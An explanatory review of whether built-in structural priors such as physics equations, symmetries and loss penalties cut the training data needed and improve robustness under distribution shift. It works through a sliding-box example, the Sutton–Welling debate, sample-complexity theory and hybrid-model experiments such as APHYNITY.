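# Do built-in structural priors reduce the data needed for robustness under distribution shift?

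## What a structural prior is and how its benefit is measured

A structural prior is knowledge about a system that researchers build into a model's equations, architecture or training loss before training. Examples include equations of motion, conservation laws and symmetries. Researchers combine these priors with learned components, usually neural networks, hoping to need fewer training examples and to get predictions that stay accurate in conditions unlike those of the training data. They use this approach for batteries, rivers, robots, molecules and the weather, under names that include physics-informed machine learning and hybrid modelling. They disagree about how much it helps, partly because they use the word "robust" for different quantities.

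### One task, three models

A robot arm pushes a box along a level table and lets go, and the task is to predict how far the box slides. School physics has a formula for this. If friction slows the box at a constant rate, the distance is

d = v² / (2μg)

where v is the speed at release, g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.8 m/s²) and μ is the coefficient of friction, a number for how strongly the box and the table grip each other. With μ = 0.3, a box released at 1 m/s slides 17 cm, and one released at 2 m/s slides 68 cm.

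A process-based model is this formula with μ fitted to a few measured slides, though in principle one is enough. But real friction varies with speed and from patch to patch, and the formula has no terms for these effects, so more data won't help the model capture them.

A data-driven model starts without the formula. An engineer records the speed, mass, surface and distance of many pushes, then trains a neural network to predict the distance from the other three. With enough pushes between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, the network can also capture the patchy friction. At 3 m/s, its prediction depends on how the fitted curve continues. Networks built from the common piecewise-linear units continue roughly in a straight line far from the data. If the straight line starts at 1.5 m/s, the network predicts 115 cm, while the formula gives 153 cm.

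A hybrid model combines a hand-specified part with a learned part. The engineer might keep the formula and train a network only on what the formula gets wrong. (Robotics groups have done this with real pushed objects, and a later section covers their measurements.)

Usage varies between fields. In *Blending machine learning and physics-based approaches for weather and climate* (2026), a classification from the UK's Met Office, Shipway, Bain and colleagues complain that "hybrid" sometimes means any mixture. They reserve it for learned and physical components that work together to produce a forecast, and call the wider family "blended". Here "hybrid" covers the wider family. "Inductive bias" is a broader term still. *On Inductive Biases for Machine Learning in Data Constrained Settings* (2023) defines it as anything that favours one solution over another independently of the observed data.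 A general preference for small weights in a network is an inductive bias, though it contains no knowledge about boxes or friction. The paper gives the usual argument for such biases, that they often make a model less flexible but reduce the data it needs.

### Ways to combine the parts, and whether training can override the prior

When the data contradict the hand-specified part of a hybrid, training can pull the predictions away from the prior in some hybrids but not in others. Braun, Raible and Huber (2026), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning in Prognostics and Health Management*, explain part of this difference through the hypothesis space, the set of all functions a model could represent. A constraint on the architecture removes functions from that set, while a penalty in the loss or a particular choice of training data only affects which function in the set training selects.

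An architectural constraint is the strongest kind of structural prior because training cannot override it. One example is equivariance, the property that transforming the input transforms the output correspondingly. On a uniform table, turning the push by 90 degrees should turn the box's displacement by 90 degrees, and an engineer can build a network for which this holds exactly, whatever its weights. This constraint is harmful if the table has a grain and boxes slide further along it than across it, because the network can then only learn a compromise between the two directions, even after a million pushes.

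A fixed model constrains predictions less than it appears to when a network supplies its inputs. Suppose a network estimates the release speed from video and the fixed formula turns that speed into a distance. If the only training signal is the final distance, the network can learn to output a false speed that makes the formula give the right answer. It can reach any positive distance this way. Training the network on measured speeds prevents this. Shipway and colleagues describe a version of this design in weather forecasting, where a learned forecast of the large-scale weather nudges the winds and temperatures inside a physical model.

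A network can also set a model's parameters. Here it might output μ from a photograph of the table, while the formula takes the measured speed directly. The predicted distance on any one surface must then grow with the square of the speed, whatever the network learns in training. If the network also receives the speed as an input, it can return μ = v²/(2gd) for whatever distance d the data contain, and the square law constrains only the sign. This extra input undoes the prior, but a diagram of the system would look almost the same.

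A residual correction is a learned term added to the formula's output:

predicted distance = v² / (2μg) + r(speed, mass, surface)

If nothing limits r, training can override the prior completely by making r cancel and replace the formula, so engineers sometimes cap the size of r. Outside the training range, the formula keeps growing as the square of speed, but r can take any value, and the sum can be less accurate than the formula alone. An even weaker variant gives the network the physical model's output as an extra input, and training can reduce the weight on that input to zero.

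A penalty in the loss leaves the network's structure alone and charges it for implausible predictions. Kapusuzoglu and Mahadevan (2026), in *Physics-Informed and Hybrid Machine Learning in Additive Manufacturing*, a study that first appeared in a journal in 2020, write the training loss as

L = L_data + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂ + … + λ_M L_M

where L_data measures the misfit to the observations, each further L measures the violation of one physical rule, and each λ sets the weight of that rule. Their task was to predict the quality of 3D-printed plastic parts, in which neighbouring strands of molten filament fuse together. They used five rules. One penalises a negative porosity (the share of empty space in the part), and another penalises a porosity higher than the part had before the strands began to fuse, since fusing closes gaps. The two engineers write that such terms ensure physically consistent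 predictions, which is more than the equation supports. A finite λ puts a price on a violation, and training will pay that price if the data pull hard enough. The penalty also acts only at the points where someone evaluates it. Braun and colleagues accordingly class penalties as soft constraints.

The last option is simulated training data. An engineer runs the formula for 10,000 imaginary pushes, trains a network on the results and then updates it with 50 real ones. Real data can override everything the network learned from the simulation. This is a borderline structural prior by the definition above, because the knowledge enters through the training examples rather than the equations, architecture or loss. Such cases are common. Shipway and colleagues point out that most machine-learning weather models train on reanalyses, which are reconstructions of past weather that physical models helped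 to produce. These "data-driven" models already contain a good deal of physics indirectly, so comparing one with a hybrid will understate what physics contributes.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and the conditions under which it is used. Suppose the training data contains pushes of light boxes on wood and felt, and of heavy boxes on wood only, all at speeds between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s.

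A heavy box on felt is then a new combination of familiar values. Mass cancels out in the formula, so the process-based model needs only the μ for felt, which it has already learned from the light boxes. An ordinary network isn't guaranteed to represent the effects of mass and surface separately, so it may or may not get this case right.

A correct equation has its clearest advantage outside the training range, such as for a push at 3 m/s, because it determines how the model extrapolates. An incorrect equation also determines this, and can lead the model to make wrong predictions.

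Now suppose someone spills a film of oil on the table. If the drag becomes proportional to speed, the distance grows in proportion to v instead of v², and heavier boxes slide further. The oil changes the underlying law that relates input to output, whereas new combinations and out-of-range values change only which inputs occur. The formula now suffers from misspecification, which means that the hand-specified part doesn't match the real system, and the prior that helped at 3 m/s makes predictions worse.

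Whether a shift changes the law or only the value of an input depends partly on which inputs the model takes. If the table is replaced with a smoother one, the law changes for a model that takes only speed and mass, but if friction is also an input, only its value changes. The process-based model can recover from the replacement with one test slide, because only μ is out of date. A network with no separate parameter for friction may have to relearn the whole curve.

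### Measures of benefit

A learning curve plots a model's test error against the number of training examples. The data-saving factor is the ratio of the numbers of examples two models need to reach a chosen error. If the network needs 400 pushes to get within 3 cm and the hybrid needs 40, the factor is 10.

The data-saving factor can depend on the error level at which it is measured. Learning curves often follow a power law over some range, error = a·n^(−b), where n is the number of examples and a and b are constants. If two models have the same b and one has half the other's a, the data-saving factor is 2^(1/b) at every error level, or 4 when b = ½. If the exponents differ, the factor changes with the error level. If the hybrid's curve flattens out at 2 cm because its formula is misspecified and its learned part cannot correct the error, there is no data-saving factor at 1 cm, because the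 hybrid never reaches that level.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) error is a model's error on data from shifted conditions. The robustness gap is the increase in its error from familiar to shifted conditions. The figures below are invented.

| Model | Error at familiar speeds | Error at faster speeds (OOD) | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process-based | 8 cm | 9 cm | 1 cm |
| Data-driven | 2 cm | 7 cm | 5 cm |
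| Hybrid | 1 cm | 3 cm | 2 cm |

The process-based model has the smallest gap but the largest error in both columns. For someone who needs the box to stop at a mark, the hybrid is the best choice, and even the plain network is better than the process-based model. A small gap doesn't imply accuracy, since a model that is 50 cm wrong everywhere has no gap. Expressing the gap as a ratio makes the hybrid look even worse, because its error triples while the process-based model's grows by an eighth.

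A data saving also does not imply a benefit under shift. Most learning curves come from tests in familiar conditions. If an engineer tests a penalty only between 0.5 and 1.5 m/s, it could cut the number of pushes needed in that range tenfold without changing the error at 3 m/s.

The table has three rows because a study that compares a hybrid only with a network cannot show whether the formula alone would have done as well. A three-way comparison tests all three on the same task. The review by Braun and colleagues shows why such comparisons are needed. It covers 212 studies on monitoring machines and predicting their failure, most of them about lithium-ion batteries and bearings. The studies consistently report better predictions than conventional baselines, whichever way they bring in the physics. These results are weaker evidence than they sound, since most such papers are written to propose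 the method they test. The reviewers find tangible benefits but too little support for some of the wider claims about overcoming the known limits of data-driven models, which they say include poor generalisation. They ask for benchmarks that compare the ways of integrating physics with one another.

### Sutton, Welling and the dispute over hand-built knowledge

The best-known case against building in knowledge is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), in which Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, drew on 70 years of AI research. In chess, massive search beat programs that relied on human understanding of the game, and search and self-play did the same in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Sutton argues that because computation keeps getting cheaper, methods that can use more of it eventually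 overtake those that rely on what their designers knew, and that working on one approach takes time away from the other.

Sutton grants that built-in knowledge "always helps in the short term", but claims that it later plateaus and can even hold back progress. He names symmetries among the things researchers should stop building in, yet he also writes that modern computer vision kept convolution and certain invariances. Convolution is a structural prior because it applies the same operation at every position in an image, so that shifting the image shifts the result. This example better fits a narrower thesis, that researchers drop detailed priors but keep a few very general ones.

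Max Welling, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, replied the following month in *Do We Still Need Models or Just More Data and Compute?* (2019). He held that nobody can settle whether human-designed models are necessary without asking how much data is available, and that explicit models matter where data are scarce or conditions change. The podcast summary for Machine Learning Street Talk's *#036*, a later interview, describes him as a strong believer in data and computation, and traces his position to the bias-variance tradeoff. In its standard form this splits a model's expected squared error into three parts:

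expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error that remains no matter how much training data there is, variance is the error that depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, and noise is the error no model can remove. A structural prior lowers variance and, where it is wrong, adds bias. In an invented example, the sliding formula has a squared bias of 4 cm² and a variance of 4/n cm² after n pushes, while the network has no bias and a variance of 400/n cm². The formula has the lower expected squared error up to 98 pushes, the two are equal at 99, and the network has the lower error after that.

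By this arithmetic, Sutton and Welling agree about more than their titles suggest, and much of their disagreement is about whether the data will ever become plentiful. In chess and Go, a program can turn computation directly into training examples by playing against itself, whereas pushing a box yields only one example per push. The arithmetic also assumes that training and test conditions match. *The Bitter Lesson* does not discuss distribution shift, where another million pushes at 1 m/s may do little to improve predictions at 3 m/s.

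Scientists who work with exact symmetries tend to side with Welling. Michael Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that some problems in lattice field theory, a way of computing the behaviour of quantum fields on a grid, are close to hopeless for traditional deep learning but become workable once researchers enforce the symmetries. Cranmer guesses that learning without them takes much more data, perhaps exponentially more. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind adds that the bitter lesson applies more to domains where domain knowledge is weak. These remarks are informal, and the exchange includes no measurements to support them. A later section covers learning curves that test the point at large scale.

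Sutton has been cautious about treating large language models as proof of his view. In lecture slides, Rogers (2026) quotes him from September 2025 as saying that they use massive computation and are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge". That knowledge comes from human text, so it is not a structural prior, but the models do not discover everything for themselves either. The argument is also unsettled among researchers who model molecules. *Six Open Questions in Machine-Learned Interatomic Potential Foundation Models* (2026), on networks that predict the forces between atoms, asks whether the field should focus on architectures with more physics in them or on larger models and datasets. Theory so far offers little help in making this choice for a particular case. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) reports that researchers still match architectures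 to datasets largely by trial and error, and that the existing principled methods have worked only in toy settings.

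## What the theory proves about data savings and shift

Theorists have proved in several settings that a correct prior saves data, and for a few simple models they can compute the saving exactly. Nearly all of these proofs assume that test and training inputs come from the same distribution. Fewer results address distribution shift, and the best known show what no learning method can do.

### Where the saving comes from

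Suppose an engineer predicts how far a box slides from a weighted sum of d measured quantities, such as the square of the release speed, the mass and the humidity. The engineer fits the weights by least squares to n measured slides, each with random noise of variance σ². Least squares picks the weights that come closest to the measured distances, noise included, so every free weight is a direction in which noise can mislead the fit. Each one adds about σ²/n to the expected squared error on new slides:

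error of the free model ≈ σ²d/n

(Errors in this section leave out the noise in the new measurement itself.)

A structural prior that settles all but k of the weights in advance removes d − k of those directions. If the prior is slightly wrong, this misspecification also adds a squared bias b²:

error of the constrained model ≈ b² + σ²k/n

When b² is zero, the data-saving factor is d/k at every error level. For example, the factor is 20 when a prior leaves 5 of 100 weights free.

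Now let b² = 0.01 and σ² = 1. The prior's typical error is then a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, which is too small to notice in any single measurement. The two models are equally accurate when

n = σ²(d − k)/b² = 95/0.01 = 9,500

and with more examples than that the free model is better. The saving shrinks well before this point. To reach a squared error of 0.1, the free model needs 1,000 examples and the constrained model 56, a factor of 18. To reach 0.02 they need 5,000 and 500, a factor of 10. The constrained model never reaches 0.01.

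The calculation depends on several assumptions. The most important is that some setting of the free model's 100 weights reproduces the real law. Otherwise the free model has a bias of its own and may never overtake the model with the prior. The noise must also be independent from slide to slide, new slides must resemble the old ones, and the number of examples n must be well above the number of weights d. (With 60 examples and 100 weights, least squares has no unique solution.) The calculation also assumes that the free model is fitted by plain least squares. Shrinking all its weights towards zero, a standard precaution, lowers its variance and so reduces the prior's advantage.

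### Symmetries

Symmetry priors have an exact version of this formula. *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) starts by averaging a predictor over all the transformations in a symmetry group, such as the four quarter-turns of a table. This splits the predictor into a symmetric part, which averaging leaves unchanged, and a remainder, which averages to zero. If the real law has the symmetry, the remainder is pure error, and removing it lowers the expected squared error by exactly the remainder's mean square. This requires the inputs to be distributed symmetrically too, so pushes must be equally common from all four sides.

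For least squares with Gaussian inputs and n > d + 1, they compute the average gain from imposing the symmetry:

gain = σ² · dim A / (n − d − 1)

Here dim A is the number of weights that the symmetry removes, or d − k in the earlier notation, so for large n the formula agrees with the approximation above. The gain depends heavily on this number. Suppose there are 100 inputs and 1,000 examples, with σ² = 1. If reordering the inputs doesn't change the output, all the weights must be equal, so the symmetry removes 99 of them and the gain is 0.11. If flipping the sign of one particular input doesn't change the output, the symmetry removes one weight and the gain is 0.001. Earlier proofs bounded only the worst case, so ordinary training might still learn the symmetry on most tasks without having it built in. Elesedy and Zaidi rule this out for least squares.

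They also cover equivariance. Suppose the box's displacement is a linear function of the push. Both are two-component vectors on the table, so a general linear model has four weights. Equivariance under quarter-turns leaves two free weights, which roughly halves the error due to noise. If the table has a grain, the part of the real law that averages to zero over the four turns becomes the constrained model's b².

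A linear model can only lose as many weights as it has, but a flexible model can gain more. Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, study kernel ridge regression, which predicts from a new input's similarity to the training inputs and penalises rough functions. When the target is exactly invariant under a group G, the error falls in proportion to

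(σ² · vol(M/G) / n)^(s/(s + m/2))

where M is the space of inputs, M/G is what remains of it after merging all the inputs that the symmetry relates, m is the dimension of M/G, and s is the number of derivatives the target has. A finite group shrinks the volume by the number of its elements, which has the same effect as multiplying n by that number. Quarter-turn symmetry makes each example worth four.

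A continuous group can also lower the dimension, which changes the exponent. Suppose a quantity on the surface of a sphere depends only on latitude, and s = 2. If the method doesn't use this symmetry, m is 2 and the exponent is 2/3, so cutting the error tenfold takes about 32 times as much data. If it does, m is 1 and the exponent is 4/5, so the same improvement takes about 18 times as much. Tahmasebi and Jegelka also prove that no method can beat their rate in the worst case by more than a constant factor, so the gain doesn't come from a loose bound.

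The saving reaches its full factor only with plenty of data. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) gives the gain at each sample size n, and it approaches the size of the group as n grows. With few examples, a kernel method can fit only coarse functions, and a larger share of those is already symmetric (a constant function has every symmetry), so the prior rules out less. Some groups grow exponentially with the number of inputs, which lends some support to Kyle Cranmer's guess that learning without symmetries may take exponentially more data. But the theorem guarantees a saving of that size only as n goes to infinity, and people usually want a prior because their data is limited.

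### Convolution and the role of training

A wide enough fully connected network, in which every unit receives every input, can imitate any convolutional network, so what the two can represent doesn't explain why convolutional networks need less data. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) look instead at training in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* When gradient descent starts a fully connected network from random Gaussian weights, rotating all the training and test inputs together doesn't change the distribution of its predictions. The prediction for a new input can then depend only on the inner products between that input and the training inputs.

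Their warm-up example shows why this is a handicap. Each input is a list of d numbers, all zero except one, and the label is the sign of that one. With fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new inputs have their non-zero number in a position that no training example covers. For those inputs, all the inner products with the training examples are zero, so the prediction is unrelated to the label, and the network is wrong at least a quarter of the time overall.

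In the main theorem, the input is 2d Gaussian numbers, and the task is to decide whether the squares of the first d add up to more than the squares of the last d. A fully connected network needs on the order of d² examples to learn this, while a two-layer convolutional network needs a number that doesn't depend on d. The fully connected network's training treats all rotations of the input alike, so if it can learn this task, it can also learn every rotated version, and specifying the right version takes on the order of d² numbers.

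The rotation argument fails for Adam, a widely used variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight. Reordering the inputs still makes no difference, though, and Li and colleagues use this to derive a weaker gap. The task is to tell whether two white pixels in an otherwise black row are adjacent or have one pixel between them. With 1,000 pixels in the row, a fully connected network needs at least 100 examples to bring its expected error down to a quarter. A convolutional network that fits its training examples perfectly needs 9 to have a 99% probability of classifying every input correctly.

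The researchers constructed these tasks to separate the two architectures. In the sum-of-squares task, the convolutional network pools each half of the input separately, so it has only a few parameters to learn. They also trained both kinds of network on real photographs, and the convolutional ones did consistently better, but the label was again artificial (which of two colour channels had the larger norm). The theorem proves that an enormous data saving can occur, but it doesn't estimate the saving for ordinary tasks such as recognising cats.

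### Physical equations in the training loss

For penalties in the loss, the theory is more forgiving of a wrong prior. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed machine learning as a kernel method*, analyse the loss

mean squared misfit + λ · ‖f‖² + μ · ‖D(f)‖²

where ‖f‖² measures the size and roughness of the fitted function f, and D(f) is the amount by which f violates a linear differential equation. The sliding law fits this scheme. For positive speeds, the equation v·f′(v) − 2f(v) = 0 has the solutions f = c·v², one for each friction coefficient, so penalising its violation pulls the fit towards the square law without fixing μ_friction in advance.

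They prove that minimising this loss is a form of kernel regression, which lets them borrow existing theory. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a further noise term, the expected squared error is at most

λ‖f*‖² + μ‖D(f*)‖² + σ²N/n

where f* is the real function. N is the effective dimension, which counts every direction in which f could vary, giving each a weight between 0 and 1 according to how weakly the penalties restrain it. The structure is the same as in linear regression, with N in place of k and μ‖D(f*)‖² in place of b². The difference is that the engineer can adjust μ. A larger μ restrains the fit more tightly against noise and also makes an error in the equation more costly. In the theorem μ shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the data eventually override a wrong equation.

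To get explicit rates, Doumèche and colleagues analyze the simplest case, in which the prior is that a function of one variable is constant. If the function is constant, the error with n examples falls as 1/n, up to logarithms. If it isn't, the error falls as n^(−2/3), which is no faster than without the prior, but this leading term is multiplied by the size of the violation, ‖D(f*)‖. Halving the violation therefore halves the term, which would otherwise take about 2.8 times as much data. In a simulation with between 10 and 10,000 examples, the fitted exponent was −1.02 when the true function was 1 and −0.77 when it was 1 + 0.1|x|, both at least as fast as the proven rates.

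For any linear equation, right or wrong, the method with suitable weights converges at least as fast as the best possible rate for functions of the given smoothness. This limits the harm a wrong equation can do, but it is little evidence that a right one helps. *Physics-informed machine learning* (2025) points out that many algorithms attain that rate, including kernel methods with no physics in them. The best μ also depends on the unknown violation of the equation. Doumèche and colleagues suggest choosing μ by a method such as cross-validation, which uses held-out examples. Those examples normally come from familiar conditions, so they favour a μ that suits those conditions.

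More recent work has made the approach practical and begun to loosen its assumptions. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2024), in *Physics-informed kernel learning*, approximate the kernel with Fourier methods and report cases where this is more accurate and faster to compute than physics-informed neural networks. Bona-Pellissier, Meanti and colleagues (2026), in *PIKS*, note that existing guarantees for such kernels mainly cover the "well-specified" setting, where the true function belongs to the kernel's own function space, and they extend the classical analysis to a new family of physics-informed kernel methods. A function in that space can still violate the physical equation, as 1 + 0.1|x| does in the simulation, so a theorem for the well-specified setting can still allow for wrong physics. The 2024 theorems do not cover non-linear equations, which govern most of fluid dynamics.

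Those theorems also measure error under the training distribution. The penalty can be applied at speeds for which there is no box-pushing data, and it may well improve predictions there, but the bound does not quantify that improvement.

### The regression example with larger inputs

The linear example shows how much can depend on this. Keep the models that the engineer trained in familiar conditions and apply them to inputs five times larger. An error in a weight now produces a prediction error five times as large, so both variance terms grow by 25, to 2,500/n for the free model and 125/n for the constrained one. What happens to b² depends on the effect that the prior neglects. With 1,000 training examples the squared errors are:

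| Model | Familiar inputs | Inputs five times larger | Training examples at which the free model overtakes under shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.100 | 2.500 | – |
| Constrained, b² stays at 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.135 | 237,500 |
| Constrained, b² grows to 0.25 | 0.015 | 0.375 | 9,500 |
| Constrained, b² grows to 4 | 0.015 | 4.125 | about 594 |

If the real law is linear and every input grows fivefold, the neglected effect grows fivefold too and b² becomes 0.25. Both models' errors then rise by the same factor and the crossover stays at 9,500. If the neglected effect depends on an input that the shift happens to leave alone, b² stays at 0.01, and the prior is worth far more under shift than it was at home. If the effect grows twentyfold, the prior's law breaks down, b² reaches 4, and the prior does harm after about 594 examples. (The factor of 25 is only approximate when one input grows by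 a different amount from the rest.)

The constrained model has the same error of 0.015 on familiar inputs in all three rows. An engineer who tests only on those inputs will find that the prior cuts the error more than sixfold, but can't tell which row applies.

The figure of 594 makes the free model look better than it is, for two reasons. First, both models have a squared error of about 4.2 at that point, more than four times the noise variance, so the free model overtakes while it is still nearly useless. Second, the calculation assumes that the free model contains the truth under the new conditions, which requires the training data to show traces of whatever breaks the prior. If the table was always dry in training and oil is later spilled on it, the data hold no such traces, so the free model is wrong too, and training on more pushes on the dry table won't correct it.

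### How networks extrapolate

A linear model has a definite form outside its training range. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines what form trained ReLU networks take there. These are the piecewise-linear networks that underestimated the fast push in the sliding example. A ReLU network has finitely many linear pieces, so its output along any direction from the origin must eventually become a straight line. For two-layer networks of infinite width trained in infinitesimal steps, the paper proves that the slope approaches a constant, with a discrepancy that shrinks in inverse proportion to distance from the origin. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the predictions became almost perfectly straight (R² above 0.99) very soon after leaving the training data.

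These networks therefore fail to extrapolate quadratics, cosines and square roots. Xu and colleagues prove that they do extrapolate a linear law, given enough data, if the training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When the researchers fixed one input at a constant or restricted some inputs to one sign, the extrapolation errors were much larger. Speeds and masses are always positive, so raw data from pushed boxes do not cover every direction, and the theorem does not guarantee extrapolation even for an oily table on which distance is proportional to speed.

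One proposed remedy is a structural prior that builds the non-linear steps of the task into the network, so that the learned parts only have to learn linear functions. One example is finding the shortest path through a road network. A standard algorithm repeatedly updates each junction's distance from the start by adding each neighbouring junction's distance to the length of the connecting road and taking the smallest sum. A graph neural network, which passes information between connected points, usually adds up the information from a point's neighbours, so its learned parts have to approximate the minimum. If the designer replaces the sum with a minimum, the learned parts only have to add two numbers, and the network extrapolates well to graphs unlike those in training.

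In another experiment, the networks predicted the motion of bodies under gravity. Xu and colleagues replaced blank inputs with each body's mass times its displacement divided by the cube of the distance, which is the form of Newton's law. This added no information, since the networks already received the masses and positions, but it made extrapolation to unseen masses and distances more accurate. The equivalent for the box would be giving the network v² instead of v.

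Across these tasks, the built-in non-linearity helped much more with unfamiliar inputs than with familiar ones. A network can learn to approximate a minimum or an inverse square from examples within the training range, but it has no examples outside that range. A learning curve measured on familiar inputs would therefore understate the value of this prior, whereas such a curve overstates the prior's value in the last row of the table above.

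Xu and colleagues prove the benefit for only one simple task, finding the largest number of connections at any point in a graph, and support the general claim with experiments. Even a network with the right operation built in extrapolates poorly if that number is the same in every training graph. A nearly right prior can also fail. A two-layer network whose units square their inputs extrapolates a quadratic law, but a four-layer network of the same units doesn't, because stacking squares produces higher powers.

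### Why no method adapts without assumptions

Better training alone can't remove the need for such knowledge. Two tables could have identical friction at release speeds up to 1.5 m/s, yet a box released at 3 m/s could slide 153 cm on one and 115 cm on the other. Data collected at speeds up to 1.5 m/s would be the same for both tables, so any method trained only on that data would make the same prediction for both. At 3 m/s, that prediction would be off by at least 19 cm on one of them.

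*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben David, Lu and colleagues, 2010) studies classification when the learner has labelled examples from the training conditions but only unlabelled examples from the new ones. It examines three assumptions: that the inputs have similar distributions in both conditions, that some classifier in the learner's class has low error in both, and that labels depend on inputs in the same way in both. The third assumption, which people often treat as mild and reasonable, doesn't guarantee success even when combined with either one of the others. The theorems apply to every algorithm that has no labels from the new conditions.

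The same researchers examine the popular remedy of giving more weight to the training examples that most resemble the new inputs. They construct pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but reweighting greatly improves the result on one and badly damages it on the other. In *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, Ben-David and Urner find that the number of examples a learner needs can grow without limit as the space of possible inputs grows. This holds even under very strong assumptions, including that a small known class contains a perfect rule for the new conditions. Most of those examples can be unlabelled and drawn from the new conditions, and such examples are often easy to collect.

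An upper bound on the error shows where a data-saving prior acts and where it doesn't. It comes from work that includes Ben-David, Crammer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 2*, a set of statistics slides, writes one version of it as

new error ≤ best possible new error + 2C√(VC(H)/n) + 2·E|f₁ − f₀| + 2·TV

H is the class of functions the model can represent, and VC(H) is its VC dimension, the largest number of points that functions in H can label in every possible way. C is a constant. E|f₁ − f₀| is the average difference between the old and new laws, and TV is the total variation distance between the old and new input distributions, which is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

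A prior that cuts VC(H) from 100 to 5 lets the engineer reach the same value of the square-root term with a twentieth of the examples. This saving is guaranteed, but it applies to the only term that shrinks with n. The two shift terms contain neither n nor H, so the prior doesn't change them. If the prior is wrong in the new conditions, it also raises the lowest error achievable there. When the training pushes stop at 1.5 m/s and the new ones are all at 3 m/s, TV is 1 and the bound exceeds 2, so it gives no information about an error rate, which can't exceed 1.

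The sliding formula avoids this problem because it has only one free parameter, so two versions of it that agree at 1 m/s must also agree at 3 m/s. If the law holds at both speeds, slow pushes are enough to predict the results of fast ones. But the formula rules out one of the two tables in advance, and the slow pushes can't show whether it ruled out the right one.

Quarter-turn equivariance has the same rigidity with respect to direction. If two equivariant models match on every northward push, they must also match on every eastward push, so an engineer could train on northward pushes alone and rely on the eastward predictions, provided the table has no grain. But the symmetry doesn't constrain how predictions change with speed. Two equivariant models can match perfectly up to 1.5 m/s and differ by any amount at 3 m/s, even though the symmetry makes each training example worth up to four.

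## Simulated systems whose true equations are known

In a simulation, the experimenter writes down the true law, generates data from it and gives the model an altered version of that law as its prior. This lets the experimenter choose which row of the regression table above applies, something an engineer with real data can't determine. The simulator can also produce any number of test runs under any conditions, so OOD error is easy to measure.

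Most of these experiments concern systems that change over time. The prior is then a differential equation, which gives the rate of change of the system's state at each moment, and a numerical solver turns it into a trajectory. The usual example is a pendulum with friction:

angular acceleration = −ω² sin θ − α · (angular speed)

Here θ is the angle from the vertical, ω sets how fast the pendulum swings and α is the strength of the damping. The experimenter generates data from the whole equation but gives the hybrid only the first term.

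### APHYNITY and the smallest possible correction

Yuan Yin and colleagues introduced a widely used method of this kind, APHYNITY, in 2020. It adds a neural network to the incomplete equation:

rate of change = F_known(state; ω) + F_learned(state)

This adds a residual correction to the rate of change instead of to the final prediction. The solver integrates the sum, and training compares the resulting trajectory with the observed one.

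With no limit on its size, the learned term could replace the known one, so many different splits between the two fit the data equally well. Wehenkel, Behrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Hybrid Learning With Expert Augmentation*, summarise how APHYNITY chooses among these splits:

minimise ‖F_learned‖, subject to the sum reproducing every training trajectory

In practice, training minimises a weighted sum of the misfit and the size of the learned term, and the weight on the misfit keeps rising as long as any misfit remains.

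For the pendulum, this rule should recover nearly the right ω. Gravity depends on the angle and friction on the speed, and these are almost uncorrelated over a full swing, so a wrong ω would only make the learned term larger. The rule would work less well if the missing effect were a spring that pulls the pendulum back in proportion to its angle. For small swings, sin θ is close to θ, so raising ω has almost the same effect as adding the spring, and the learned term is smallest at a wrong ω. A small learned term means that the known equation accounts for as much of the data as it can, but its parameters may still be wrong.

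### Failure on slower pendulums, and a remedy

In its basic form, APHYNITY fits one system with one value of ω. To cover many pendulums, it needs an encoder, a second network that estimates a pendulum's parameters from the first few seconds of its motion. Wehenkel and colleagues trained such a hybrid on 1,000 simulated pendulums with ω between 1.5 and 3.1, then tested it on pendulums with ω between 0.5 and 1.5. The hybrid received 5 seconds of motion and had to predict the motion up to 20 seconds. They ran similar tests on an electrical circuit, with a prior that leaves out the resistance, and on two substances that spread and react on a grid, with a prior that covers only the spreading.

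The table gives typical mean squared errors, converted from the average log errors that they report.

| System | APHYNITY, familiar | APHYNITY, shifted | Shifted, after the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 0.067 | 0.41 | 0.037 |
| Circuit | 0.0018 | 0.082 | 0.050 |
| Reaction and diffusion | 0.055 | 2.7 | 0.055 |

The error grew about sixfold for the pendulum and more than fortyfold for the other two. The law of gravity in the prior holds for slow pendulums as well as fast ones, and the hybrid could have used it with the right ω. Wehenkel and colleagues trace the failure to the encoder, an ordinary network with no built-in physics. Slow pendulums produce curves unlike any in its training data. At ω = 0.5 a small swing takes 12.6 seconds, so the encoder receives less than half a swing, whereas every training pendulum completed at least one in the same time. The first section described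 this weakness in fixed formulas whose inputs come from a network.

Their remedy, expert augmentation, retrains only the encoder. The engineer first trains the hybrid as usual, freezes its learned term, and chooses a wider range for ω, here 0.5 to 3.5. To generate artificial trajectories, the engineer runs the hybrid with ω values drawn from this range and damping values that the encoder has inferred from the training pendulums. The encoder then trains on both the original and artificial trajectories. Since the engineer knows which ω produced each artificial trajectory, training can also penalise errors in ω directly.

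The method assumes that the learned term is exact over the wider range, which Wehenkel and colleagues call a strong assumption. The pendulum experiment is a weak test of this assumption because slower pendulums pass only through combinations of angle and speed that faster ones covered, so the learned friction term never has to extrapolate. A shift towards faster pendulums would have been a harder test.

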